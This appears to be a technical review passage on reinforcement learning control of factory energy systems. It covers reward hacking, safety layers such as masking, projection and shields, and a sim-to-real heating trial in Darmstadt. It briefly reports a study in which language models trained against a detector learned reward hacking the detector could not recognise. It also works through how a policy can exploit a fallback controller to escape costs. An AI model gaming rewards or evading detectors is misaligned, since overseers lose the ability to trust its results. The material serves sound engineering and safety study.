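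Their alternative trains a PPO policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the written one. It scored −11.01 in the epidemic, or −9.90 when they also specified which quantities the reward could contain. For traffic, both versions scored slightly lower than the older method on the true reward. The approach still needs a trusted policy and an assumed correlation, and Liu and colleagues say it will perform poorly if the written reward is barely related to the true one.

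### Discounting uncertain rewards

A controller can also give less weight to rewards that seem unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several estimates of each command's value and scores the command as

$$\frac{\bar Q}{1 + k\,(a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ the disagreement between the estimates, and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement between people who rate the outcome. The settings $k$, $a$ and $b$ control how strongly disagreement counts. In a small grid with three traps that paid a misleading reward, visits to the traps over the last 100 episodes fell by 93.6%, from about 4,290 with a standard learner to 274. The raters were simulated. The average reward also fell to 1.23 per episode, although reaching the goal paid 10, so the agent seems to have avoided the traps without often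 reaching the goal.

The formula favours uncertain commands when rewards are based on energy costs, because those rewards are negative and dividing a negative number by more than 1 brings it closer to zero. A command with an expected total of −30 and enough disagreement to double the denominator would score −15, ahead of a well-understood command at −20. Adding a constant to make every value positive would fix this, but the size of the constant would then affect how much uncertainty lowers the score.

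The method also assumes that wrong rewards come with high uncertainty. A missing term in a handwritten formula breaks that assumption. All the estimates would be trained on the same electricity bill, so they would all show that dropping the evening load saves money.

### Detecting abnormal policies

An engineer can also leave the training unchanged and test each finished policy for unusual behaviour. Pan and colleagues compared 74 policies from the traffic and epidemic tasks, 38 of them problematic, with trusted policies from smaller networks. Their detectors measured how differently the tested and trusted policies would act in the same situations. No detector worked well on every task. One rated a problematic policy as more unusual than an acceptable one 88% of the time on the epidemic task, but only 57% of the time on one of the traffic tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Another scored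 only 45% on the epidemic task.

Unusual behaviour is not necessarily bad, and what a detector flags depends on what it compares. In the example factory, the policy that drops load gives the battery exactly the same commands as the existing rule that stores the surplus, while the policy that buys cheap power gives it different ones. A detector that compared only battery commands would therefore flag the policy that buys cheap power, which is the best one, and miss the policy that drops load, which is the worst.

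*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors and tests them on games, simulated robots and other tasks, but again not on energy dispatch. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, about 22% of the alarms were false, and the detectors missed about 18% of the hacking. Two of the six compare the written reward with the true objective, so they work only where someone can measure it. Plant operators who can do so would already see most of the problem in their logs.

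*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that training language models with a reward penalty whenever a detector raised an alarm led to high rates of hacking that the detector could not recognise. An engineer who wants to keep relying on a detector should therefore leave its output out of the reward.

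## Limits between the policy and the equipment

A single wrong command can damage a machine within minutes, while money wasted by a wrong reward can go unnoticed for months. Engineers therefore place software between the policy and the equipment to block or correct such commands. The policy keeps learning from what happens next, so how this software handles a forbidden command also affects training.

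### Commands that cause damage

| Command | Physical harm | Why a penalty may not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a motor on and off every few minutes | Each start draws several times the running current, which heats the windings and wears the switch contacts | One more switch can save more than its penalty |
| Stopping a generator soon after starting it | The engine never warms up fully, so water and unburnt fuel collect in the oil | The damage appears months later, so nobody notices that the penalty is too low |
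| Changing output steeply | Hot metal parts expand unevenly and can crack | A simulator with hourly steps records only average power |
| Charging a full battery | The cells overheat and can catch fire | Many simulators just stop charging at 100%, so the policy never experiences the harm |
| Exceeding a rated power | Cables and inverters overheat, or a breaker trips and cuts off the site | A short overload disappears in the average over a step |

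A policy trained with a penalty for a harmful command will still issue that command when the saving is larger than the penalty. Suppose the example factory adds a 60 kW generator that makes electricity for €0.20 per kWh. In the evening, when grid power costs €0.30 per kWh, running it for 15 minutes saves €1.50, so a start penalty of €2 prevents such short runs. If the grid price rises to €1.50 per kWh, the same run saves €19.50, and the penalty no longer prevents it.

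PPO also gives every command some probability, so a penalty makes a harmful command rarer but doesn't rule it out. At a chance of 1 in 10,000 per three-minute step, the controller would issue it about once every three weeks. After training, operators can make the controller always use the most probable command, but the network may still be wrong in situations that were rare in training. Constrained training with a multiplier doesn't rule out harmful commands either, because it limits only the expected total of violations.

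### What the battery can accept

Some limits are fixed, such as a cable's rating. A battery's limits change as it fills and empties. Atef and colleagues give the highest charging and discharging power for one step as

$$c_{\max} = \min\left(P_{\max},\; \frac{E_{\max}-E_t}{\eta_c\,\Delta t}\right), \qquad d_{\max} = \min\left(P_{\max},\; \frac{(E_t-E_{\min})\,\eta_d}{\Delta t}\right)$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the rated power, $E_t$ the stored energy, $E_{\min}$ and $E_{\max}$ its permitted limits, $\Delta t$ the length of the step, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_d$ the charging and discharging efficiencies.

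After two hours of charging at 50 kW, the example factory's battery holds 90 of its 100 kWh. Only 90% of the incoming energy reaches the cells, so the battery can charge at no more than 10/0.9 = 11.1 kW over the next hour. It could deliver 81 kWh, but its rating limits discharging to 50 kW. After an hour at that rate, it holds 34.4 kWh and can deliver only 31 kW in the following hour. The charging limit also depends on the step length, and at 90 kWh it would be 44.4 kW with quarter-hour steps.

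### Four ways to handle an impossible command

Suppose the policy asks the battery to charge at 50 kW for a third hour. The software can respond in four ways.

| Treatment | Charging power | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent clipping | 11.1 kW | Asking for 50 kW earns the same as asking for 11.1 kW |
| Clipping with a penalty of €0.05 per excess kW | 11.1 kW | Asking for 50 kW costs an extra €1.94 |
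| Masking, with commands in steps of 10 kW | at most 10 kW | Commands of 20 kW and above are unavailable |
| Projection | 11.1 kW | The same as with silent clipping, unless the designer adds a penalty |

Silent clipping is the easiest method to program, but it can mislead the policy about what its commands do. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) describes a similar problem in a controller that disconnects transmission lines. Replacing an attempt to disconnect a dead line with "do nothing" makes it hard for the learner to distinguish invalid commands from deliberate waiting.

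*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* penalizes the policy for choosing more power than the battery can take or give, and bases the penalty on the size of the excess. This is more informative than a fixed penalty, because choosing 12 kW then leads to a much smaller penalty than choosing 50 kW.

Masking rules out impossible commands before the policy chooses one. The software sets the score of each impossible command so low that its probability becomes zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This suits a policy that picks from a list, although a list can be less precise, as with the 1.1 kW that the factory's battery leaves unused here.

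A mask can also make a hard task learnable. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) reports a load-management task in which the controller could switch a load off only a limited number of times. The mask let it do so only when predicted consumption was above a threshold. Without the mask, the learner found no effective policy. But this mask depends on someone's judgement about good control, and a badly chosen threshold could rule out the best commands.

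Projection and clipping give the same result for a single battery but differ when several commands share a limit. Suppose the factory's grid connection is rated at 100 kW, the load is 60 kW, and the policy requests 50 kW for battery charging and 30 kW for an electric heater. Only 40 kW is available. Projection finds the nearest permitted pair, 30 kW for the battery and 10 kW for the heater, which cuts each request by 20 kW. Clipping the commands one after another would give the battery all 40 kW and the heater nothing, because the battery came first in the program.

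### Learning from a command the battery did not execute

Projection maps many requests to one executed command. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. With 90 kWh in the factory's battery, requests for 12, 30 and 50 kW all lead to the same charging power, the same reward and the same next state. The three requests therefore have equal advantages, and training provides no signal to move the policy from 50 kW towards 12 kW.

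A full battery can get stuck if the policy keeps commanding it to charge. Suppose the policy draws its commands from a normal distribution centred on charging at 50 kW, with a standard deviation of 10 kW. The software turns every charging command into zero, so the policy can only learn that discharging would earn money if it draws a command more than five standard deviations from the centre. That happens about once in 3.5 million draws, or once every 20 years with three-minute steps. An empty battery can get stuck in the same way if the policy keeps commanding it to discharge.

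Storing the wrong command during training can make matters worse. The software should store the command that the policy drew, along with its probability, even if the battery executed a different one. Markgraf and colleagues cite a proof that basic policy-gradient updates then remain correct on average. But suppose the software stores the executed 11.1 kW, and charging turned out badly because the price fell. The update then makes 11.1 kW less probable by moving the centre of the bell curve further away from it, to above 50 kW. As a result, the policy requests even more charging when it should request less.

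Markgraf's team added a penalty proportional to the square of the correction and tested it with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. The penalty greatly improved results in balancing a pendulum and a drone, and slightly improved them in an energy task that traded room temperature against electricity cost. It made results slightly worse in a navigation task where the best route passed close to obstacles. Battery dispatch can resemble that task, since the best command often uses full power or fills the battery completely. The team did not test PPO, and their theory does not cover its clipped updates.

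Two studies suggest that projection may interfere with PPO training, though neither isolated its effect. In *Multi-market Energy Optimization with Renewables via Reinforcement Learning*, Werner and Kumar (2023) put the projection inside a simulated plant with two batteries, found that it affected the stability of learning, and began work on a simpler version. Atef and colleagues list an interaction between projection and policy updates among the possible causes of the collapse in their training run.

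### Teaching the feasible range

Another remedy teaches the policy the battery's limits directly. Jeong, Ku and Park (2024), in *Time-Varying Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Control*, added an extra term to PPO's training objective. With charging power counted as positive and discharging as negative, the term is

$$\max(\mu - c_{\max},\, 0)^2 + \max(-d_{\max} - \mu,\, 0)^2$$

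where $\mu$ is the centre of the policy's bell curve. Training minimises this term alongside PPO's usual objective. The term is zero inside the feasible range. With 90 kWh in the factory's battery and $\mu$ at 50 kW, it pushes $\mu$ down to 11.1 kW and then stops, whatever the reward.

Jeong and colleagues tested three versions of PPO on a simulated 100 MWh battery that traded at British wholesale prices from 2017. The following table gives averages in dollars per half-hour.

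| Training | Charging cost | Revenue | Wear | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.00 | 4.86 | 0.08 | 4.78 |
| Penalty in the reward | 40.04 | 53.25 | 1.69 | 11.51 |
| Feasible-range term | 37.49 | 54.09 | 1.71 | 14.88 |

With PPO alone, the controller sold the energy initially in the battery and then did nothing. Adding the penalty made it trade, but Jeong and colleagues say it also made the controller avoid completely filling or emptying the battery. One likely reason is that PPO explores at random, so near those limits even a sensible policy often samples an impossible command and is penalised. The feasible-range term applies only to the centre of the distribution PPO samples from, so random overshoots are not penalised. Profit with this term was 29% higher than with the penalty.

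The test covered only 500 half-hours of prices, or about ten days. The wear figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated charge of $10 per MWh. That charge would imply that PPO alone sold its energy for about $600 per MWh, over three times the highest price in the data. The figures fit a charge of about $1 instead. At $10, the same trades would have lost $3.70 per half-hour with the penalty and $0.55 with the feasible-range term, although controllers trained at the higher charge would probably have traded less.

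Later work does not clearly support the 2024 result. Markgraf and colleagues also tried a loss on the centre of the policy's curve, but with A2C a penalty in the reward usually did better. The two studies used different tasks and algorithms, so an engineer has to test both remedies on the plant in question.

*Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) compares masking with projection for a simulated 2.5 MW battery in New York by turning each layer on or off while testing five trained PPO policies. With the mask off, each policy made about 2,259 impossible requests, or one in every three hourly decisions. Projection corrected them all, and profit over two weeks fell only from $18.04 to $17.28. With both layers off, each policy broke the battery's limit on sudden power changes about 23 times.

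So a battery that stays within its limits may still have a policy that constantly chooses actions that would break them. The policies had probably trained behind the mask, so training would have given them no incentive to learn the limits. Chen and colleagues changed the layers only after training, so their results don't show which layer is better to train with.

### Rate limits and minimum run times

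A rate limit restricts how much a command can change from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues allowed a change of 20% of rated power per hourly step. For the factory's battery that would be 10 kW, so a swing from full charging to full discharging would take ten hours. With three-minute steps and the same 10 kW limit, the swing would take half an hour. An engineer who changes the step length therefore has to recalculate the rate limit.

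Limits can also conflict with each other. After the factory's battery has charged at 50 kW for two hours, a rate limit of 10 kW per hour would require it to keep charging at 40 kW or more, but its remaining capacity allows only 11.1 kW, so no command satisfies both limits. Either the software has to predict this and slow the charging earlier, or the engineer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

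A minimum run time, such as the three hours at Darmstadt, works like a mask with a timer. The observation must include the timer, and for a rate limit it must include the previous command. Otherwise, the same request leads to different results for reasons the policy cannot observe.

A minimum run time can also cause waste. If a 30 kW generator has to run for another hour while the battery is full and solar power already exceeds the load, the factory has to curtail another 30 kWh, because it cannot export.

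### Shields and fallback controllers

A shield checks commands against a model of the plant. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives the learner a list of safe commands before each choice and is meant to interfere as little as possible. Other shields check the command after the learner chooses it. The one in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces any command it cannot verify with one from a proven fallback controller. The plant then stays within the specified limits, provided it starts in a state the fallback can handle and the model is correct, but these replacements can make its operation inefficient.

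A fallback controller can also take over completely, for example when a sensor fails or a temperature gets too high. At a factory, the existing priority rule is the obvious choice. The fallback must take over while it can still keep essential machines running. If those machines draw 40 kW and a backup generator needs half an hour to start, the battery must deliver 20 kWh in the meantime, so the handover must happen before the stored energy drops below 22.2 kWh. The fallback should also keep control for a minimum time. Otherwise, control could pass back and forth at every step and cause the rapid switching that the limits are meant to prevent.

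The policy should train with the same safety software that it will run with. *FAITH* (2026) reports that PPO earned less when its training left out the effects of its safety filter, because it did not adapt to them. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained with the filter they would later use and learned strategies that avoided needless corrections. That filter searches for the nearest safe command and uses a fallback policy when it finds none.

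A policy trained behind a shield may still be unsafe without it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that had trained with a shield did worse without it than agents that had never had one, even when they had lost 100 points for each blocked command. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a badly designed shield can also make a policy too cautious, because the policy never experiences some situations.

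### How a policy can exploit its fallback

Suppose a forbidden command puts the priority rule in control of the example factory for the rest of the day, and training counts only the hours before that switch. Solar power covers the load in the first two hours, so a policy that buys nothing has a cost of zero by the start of the evening. If it then issues a forbidden command, the priority rule buys the evening power and the policy's score stays at zero, which is better than the −15.70 scored by the best policy that never issues a forbidden command.

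The actual bill is €21.42 if the policy stores the surplus and €36.00 if it leaves the battery idle, but the reward is the same in both cases. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the policy to store the surplus for the evening. Every command the equipment receives is safe, so a log of executed commands would contain no violations.

A fixed fee for each handover, like a penalty for tripping the plant, has to exceed the cost the policy avoids, which is €15.70 on this day and more when prices are higher. It is better to keep the episode running and subtract the fallback's full cost from the reward, including fuel, generator starts and unserved demand.

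Free handovers can still hinder training after this repair. Early in training, a nearly random policy might score −30 on an average day, while handing over at once scores −21.42. PPO may then learn to hand over every morning and never find the policy that scores −15.70. A fee of €10 per handover would lower the score for handing over to −31.42 and remove the incentive. The policy must not be able to avoid the fee by preventing a handover, so the software should trigger handovers from measurements such as temperature and stored energy.

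The same reasoning applies to smaller corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) subtracts a penalty from the reward based on the difference between the requested and corrected commands, which rewards the policy for relying less on the filter.

### Process limits in a steelworks

In a factory, a command can be within every power rating and still ruin the product. In *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch of Process Loads*, Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built the limits of the production process into PPO for a simulated steelworks with three production lines. On each line, an arc furnace melts scrap for 40 to 50 minutes, a ladle furnace refines the steel for 20 to 30 minutes, and a casting machine solidifies it in 30 minutes. Each batch must reach the next machine within ten minutes. The plant must finish 54 batches a day, and the controller issues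 a command every five minutes.

The software first works out which combinations of machines may run. It then shifts the probability of each forbidden combination to permitted ones, giving more to those that resemble it. For a command with ten on/off decisions, a replacement that changes one of them gets about 2.7 times as much of that probability as an equally preferred replacement that changes two. An ordinary mask would remove the forbidden combinations and scale up the rest, regardless of resemblance.

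PPO then learns from the adjusted probabilities, so it trains on the combination the plant executes. A multiplier also penalises the policy if the software has to change more than 5% of its decisions on average. This teaches the policy to make permitted requests itself, although the limits stay in place after training.

Paizulamu and colleagues prove that every permitted combination leaves at least one permitted combination for the next step, so the plant cannot reach a deadlock like the one caused by the battery's conflicting limits. The proof depends on the processing times. For example, the ladle furnace needs at most 30 minutes and the next batch spends at least 40 in the arc furnace, so the ladle furnace is always free before that batch arrives.

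| Method | Electricity cost per day ($) | Days meeting the quota | Process losses | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with process limits | 29,423 | 100% | 0% | 0.18 ms |
| PPO with penalties only | – | 0% | 72.1% | 0.11 ms |
| Fixed production pace | 57,946 | 100% | 0% | – |
| Repeated optimisation | 39,721 | 100% | 0% | 9.8 s |

With process limits, PPO cost 49.2% less than the fixed pace and 25.9% less than repeated optimisation. The optimiser planned only three hours ahead, so one with a longer horizon might have done better. It took 9.8 seconds per decision, which would fit easily into a five-minute step. All the results come from simulation, on 15 days that the researchers apparently also used to select the policy.

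With penalties alone, the reward rose during training while output fell far below 54 batches. The penalty weights may explain this. Losing a batch between the two furnaces cost $14,000, and each batch missing from the quota cost $25,000. A ruined batch therefore cost $39,000, while one never started cost only $25,000. Before electricity costs, starting a batch pays only if its chance of success is above 36%. With 72.1% of batches lost, the policy was below that threshold and could raise its reward by making less steel.

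### What the limits leave open

A limit protects the equipment only if the measurements behind it are accurate. If the factory's meter shows 90 kWh when the battery holds 97, an hour of charging at the permitted 11.1 kW would take it to 107 kWh. The software therefore needs a safety margin, and the battery needs protection that works independently of the controller.

The limits also do little to protect output or control cost. At the steelworks, the daily quota remained a penalty in the reward rather than a limit. When Paizulamu and colleagues raised the forecast error to 50%, production fell to about 50 batches on a few days, although the process limits still applied. In the example factory, the policy could leave the battery idle or shut down most of the evening shift without breaking any battery limit.

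Atef and colleagues' hydrogen microgrid also executed only feasible commands, yet it curtailed 104 MWh of renewable energy in a year. With more frequent grid outages, curtailment rose to 578 MWh. Some of the curtailment was unavoidable because the site could not export during an outage, but the feasibility checks gave the controller no incentive to avoid the rest.

Chen and colleagues provide a clearer case because they ran several controllers under the same limits. An MPC controller whose cost function ignored battery wear lost $686 every two weeks by trading too often. A version that included a wear charge earned $23.

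## One reward in simulation and in a real factory

Almost all the results so far come from simulations. For the heating network in Darmstadt, however, Lademann and colleagues used the same reward to score a PPO policy on a simulated plant and on the real one. The policy scored higher than the existing rules in simulation but lower in the factory.

### The heating network

The ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt has three thermal networks. The team chose the high-temperature one because the weather hardly affects it, which makes experiments easier to repeat.

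The network has a gas boiler and two combined heat and power units, whose electricity supplies the factory or goes to the grid. *The ETA Factory*, an equipment list from the European university alliance Unite!, gives the units' models as EM-9/20 and EM-6/15, which stand for roughly 9 and 6 kW of electricity and 20 and 15 kW of heat. The active store, a vacuum-insulated tank, lets the units run when electricity is expensive by storing their heat for later. The controller can't control the buffer tank directly.

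The water at the top of the buffer should be at 70°C when the factory is producing and 55°C when it only heats the building. The temperature in the middle must stay between 45 and 85°C during production and between 40 and 85°C otherwise. If it leaves that range, the plant's control computer switches to the existing rules until the temperature recovers. This fallback protects the plant but does little to maintain the quality of supply, since the lower limit during production is 25 degrees below the target for the top of the buffer.

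The policy issues a command every 180 seconds. For the boiler and each heat and power unit, it can choose only off or one of two temperatures. A mask keeps a heat and power unit on for at least three hours.

Lademann and colleagues took these settings from the existing rules and did not let the policy set arbitrary temperatures. This makes operation more stable, but they acknowledge that it may also exclude the best commands.

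### Weights set against the existing rules

The reward subtracts energy and maintenance costs, as well as penalties for cool water, switch-ons, short runs and training episodes that end early. The electricity price follows the day-ahead market, and the power the units generate reduces energy costs.

Costs in money need no weights, so the team weighted only the other four terms, using the existing rules as a reference to help catch absurd weights. If the rules kept the factory supplied but the reward still penalized them far more for cool water than for gas, the temperature weight would probably be too high. But the rules don't show how much a degree of missing heat costs a production process, because nobody designed them with that in mind.

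The policy trained on seven-day episodes, so each one covered daily price cycles and a weekend. In training, failure could end an episode early, but in the factory the fallback takes over after a failure and the policy later resumes control.

### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

| Measure | Rules, simulated | PPO, simulated | Rules, real | PPO, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
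| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of a heat and power unit (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Carbon dioxide (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |
| Reward per day | −20.4 | −14.9 | −31.7 | −99.0 |

In simulation, PPO cut the operating cost by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the real plant, the operating cost was 4% higher than with the rules, and the temperature shortfall was about three times as large. Only emissions remained slightly lower.

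Energy costs explain very little of the difference in real reward. The rules' total of −95 includes energy costs and all penalties, so their energy costs were at most 95 points. PPO's energy cost 3.6% more per kWh, which adds at most 3.4 points if both controllers delivered the same energy. The remaining 199 or so points of the 202-point gap must come from penalties, and Lademann and colleagues attribute PPO's lower total to the temperature shortfall.

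The two real runs also started with different tank temperatures, which the team could not control. A cubic metre of water that starts 20 degrees hotter holds about 23 kWh of extra heat, which a controller can use for free. The team normalised the first five measures in the table to allow for this, but not the total reward. It repeated the heat demand, electricity demand and operating mode for both controllers, but does not list energy prices among these conditions, so part of the 0.3-cent cost difference could come from prices.

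Three days are too few to show whether a 4% cost difference is real. Even in the month-long house trial by Mulayim and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the learned controller's energy saving ran from 2.6% to 38.3%. The Darmstadt network depends less on the weather, but its operators would still need a much longer trial.

The temperature result is harder to dismiss, because a bad start is unlikely to explain all of it. If the shortfall is an average over time, PPO's extra 2.4 K over 72 hours comes to 173 kelvin-hours. A buffer that started 20 K too cold would have to stay that cold for more than eight hours to produce that total.

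### The policy that training produced

In simulation and in the factory, the policy kept the active store on all the time and frequently switched it between charging and discharging. The policy never ran the second heat and power unit. Neither pattern took advantage of changes in the electricity price.

Lademann and colleagues point out that constant use of the store makes the network more stable, because a larger mass of hot water changes temperature more slowly. The reward may also have penalised this use too little. It penalises switching a component on, but the team does not specify whether this includes a store reversing direction without switching off. If it doesn't, the reward does not account for any wear on valves and pumps from reversals, or any mixing of the hot and cool layers in the tank.

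Leaving the second unit off may have been reasonable. If the reward counts money in euros, PPO's simulated total of −1,345 means it spent at most €1,345 on energy in 90 days. At 7.2 cents per kWh, that buys about 18,700 kWh, an average of less than 9 kW. Even the smaller unit makes 15 kW of heat, and the boiler could help at peak times. Still, running both units while electricity was expensive and storing the heat might have saved more.

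Early training may also have steered PPO away from the second unit. A policy that picks settings at random has a two-thirds chance of switching on an idle unit at each step, and the mask then keeps it on for three hours. Both units would run about 98% of the time and soon overheat the tanks. PPO could quickly stop this by keeping one unit off, and it may never have found a better use for that unit. The published results can't confirm this conjecture.

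Under PPO, the simulated heat and power units also ran for an average of 4.4 hours at a time instead of 15.6, which means about three and a half times as many starts for the same total running time. The average was still above the manufacturer's minimum of three hours. The total reward rose despite the penalty for each start, so the shorter runs were consistent with the reward weights. Lademann and colleagues describe longer runs as generally better for the machines, and an operator who wants them would have to raise the switching penalty.

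### Why prices had so little effect

Lademann and colleagues suggest three connected reasons why the policy did not use price swings: it received no forecasts, the reward weights and delayed savings gave it too little incentive, and the discount factor undervalued later rewards.

The policy observed the current price but no future prices. The listed observations also omit the time of day, so the policy could not learn which hours are usually expensive. Future prices would have been easy to supply, because a day-ahead market sets them the day before. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which price and weather predictions helped a learner reach a good policy quickly.

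The simulated totals give some support to the second explanation. PPO's energy costs were at most 1,345 points, and energy cost 22% more per kWh under the rules. Again assuming equal energy delivered, cheaper energy can account for at most 299 points of PPO's 494-point lead, so at least 195 points came from smaller penalties. Keeping the water near its target improves the reward within a few steps, while storing heat for an expensive period is harder to learn and improves it only hours later. PPO could do well on this reward without learning to store heat.

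The third explanation is difficult to check because Lademann and colleagues do not report the discount factor they used. A factor as low as 0.99 would give savings 12 hours away very little weight. Their search compared candidates on undiscounted totals, so it should have favoured a higher factor if PPO learned equally well with one. However, Jacobs and colleagues cite a study of a heating network in which a higher factor could increase rewards but made training less stable. The search may therefore have selected a factor that was easy to learn with but too low for storage.

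Retraining in the simulator could separate the three explanations without using the real plant. Changing one thing at a time might not be enough, because a forecast for tomorrow barely helps a policy whose discount factor gives tomorrow almost no weight. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight training set-ups, each with several random seeds.

A policy can also save a lot of money without reacting much to prices. The same institute trained PPO on a simulated cooling system for a metalworking plant, with a similar reward for costs, temperature limits and switching. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 36 observed quantities influenced the policy's commands on one hot September day. Water temperatures had the most influence, and the electricity price had very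 little. The policy still cut energy costs by 29% over a year, largely by letting the water run warmer and using the chillers less.

That saving fell to 15.7% in a year of data that PPO had not trained on. The simulated plant was the same in both years, so unfamiliar data alone can cut a saving by almost half. If the 90 test days at Darmstadt overlapped with the training data, unfamiliar data may also explain some of the drop between simulation and factory.

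### A wrong reward or a wrong simulator

A correct reward can still lead to a bad policy if the simulator is wrong. Suppose a simulator of the example factory assumes that the battery is 95% efficient in each direction, when the real figure is 90%. Power costs €0.10 per kWh now and €0.115 in the evening. Each kWh bought now and stored for the evening gains about 0.4 cents in the simulator but loses about 0.7 cents in the real factory. PPO trained in this simulator would learn to make the trade even if the reward measured the electricity bill exactly.

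The engineer can detect this kind of error by calculating the same reward from real meter readings, because the total is worse than with an idle battery. But if the reward itself is wrong, the total can look good even when the real plant runs badly.

At Darmstadt, the policy scored worse than the rules on the reward formula used to train it, so reward hacking does not explain the result. There is no evidence that the policy exploited a particular flaw in the simulator. However, training keeps the policies that score best in the simulator, so it favours those whose performance the simulator overestimates. Some drop in performance on the real plant is therefore likely even if the simulator's errors are random.

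The temperatures are the best evidence that the simulator was at fault. Under the existing rules, the shortfall was 1.1 K in both the simulator and the factory. Under PPO, it was 0.9 K in the simulator and 3.5 K in the factory. The simulator seems to have predicted the rules' results well and the learned policy's badly. The comparison isn't exact, because the 90 simulated days and the three real days had different demand. Simulating the same three days with both controllers would remove that difference.

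The way the team checked the simulator may explain the pattern. In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues compared an earlier version of the simulator with the real network for 24 hours while the conventional controller ran both. That version used 13.3% less electricity and 11.6% less gas than the real network. The version used to train the policy had errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days.

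Those figures compare total energy, so they can miss errors in timing. A simulator that uses 20% too much gas all morning and 20% too little all afternoon could still get the day's total right, even though its water temperatures were wrong for hours. Several calibrated parameters were also at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the calibration was compensating for something missing from the model or for faulty measurements.

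A test under the existing rules also covers only the situations those rules create. The learned policy ran the plant very differently, with the store repeatedly switching between charging and discharging. If each switch mixed the hot and cool layers of water more than in the simulator, the real supply would have been colder than predicted. With only three sensors in each tank, this error would be easy to miss. The published results do not show whether it happened.

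The policy's failure to respond to prices must have a different cause, because it already occurred in the simulator. A more accurate simulator might not have fixed it, just as better reward weights might not have kept the real water hot. An engineer could help to isolate the effect of the reward by using an ordinary optimiser to find the best simulated schedule under the same reward. If that schedule took advantage of price swings, the weights would not be the cause, and the engineer could concentrate on the observations, the discount factor and the training.

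### Planning, bidding and other field trials

The Darmstadt team also tested MPC and a market-based controller on the same network. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) contains data from simulated and real runs of both controllers and PPO. In market-based control, software agents bid to buy and offer to sell energy, and a local auction matches them. The published comparison above covers only PPO and the existing rules, so it can't show whether MPC or market-based control would have been a better choice.

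The MPC runs are particularly useful for finding the cause of the gap because MPC also depends on a model of the plant. If its lead over the rules disappeared in the factory too, modelling errors would be a likely cause for both controllers. If MPC kept its lead, that would suggest a weakness in the learned policy, although MPC also benefits from replanning with fresh measurements at every step.

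Learned controllers are rarely tried in a real plant. According to a review that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite, only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for building control had applied it in a real building. *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control* (Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik, 2026) also notes that most studies rely on simulations or short trials.

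Some of these controllers have worked well after moving from simulation to real buildings. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a controller on a simulated copy of a house, then ran it without further training in the real, occupied house for part of a heating season. It kept the rooms within their comfort limits. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe another controller, trained on a calibrated model and then used in a building for a two-month cooling season. It controlled the indoor temperature 68% better than the best set of rules and used no more energy.

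Underfloor heating reacts slowly, which makes it hard to control but may give a controller time to correct a modelling error before anyone notices. The Darmstadt policy had to hold the water itself at temperature while production drew heat from it.

Training on real equipment avoids a simulator's errors, but the site pays for the agent's mistakes while it learns. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in a home energy system, with a safety layer that corrected dangerous commands during training. Simple rules, model predictive control and a decision tree generated from data all had about the same costs. The reinforcement learning agent, which trained as it ran, had costs 25.5% higher.

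Lademann and colleagues plan to try training the policy on the factory's recorded data, which would make it less dependent on the simulator. Data recorded under the existing rules contain little information about commands that those rules never give, so the team would still have to test any new behaviour on the plant.

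## Checks before a learned policy controls equipment

A test on the real plant includes everything the simulator leaves out, but mistakes there cost money and can damage machines, so it makes sense to look for faults in safer settings first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends starting with scenarios that training did not use, followed by stress tests in the simulator and a replay of recorded data. The policy then runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data and logs its commands while the existing controller keeps running the plant. After that, it gets limited control, and full control only after someone has tested the monitoring and the return to the old controller. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for data-centre cooling, adds a test with real control hardware before shadow mode and begins live control on a non-critical part of the plant.

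The table below adapts this order to the example factory, adding an audit of the reward at the start and an independent measurement of savings at the end.

| Stage | Pass condition | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit the reward by hand | Adding any known fault to a sound policy lowers the reward | Don't train while any fault raises the reward |
| 2. Simulate unseen periods | Every training run beats the idle battery and the existing rules on the full bill, with no unserved demand | Return to training if any run fails, even if the best one passes |
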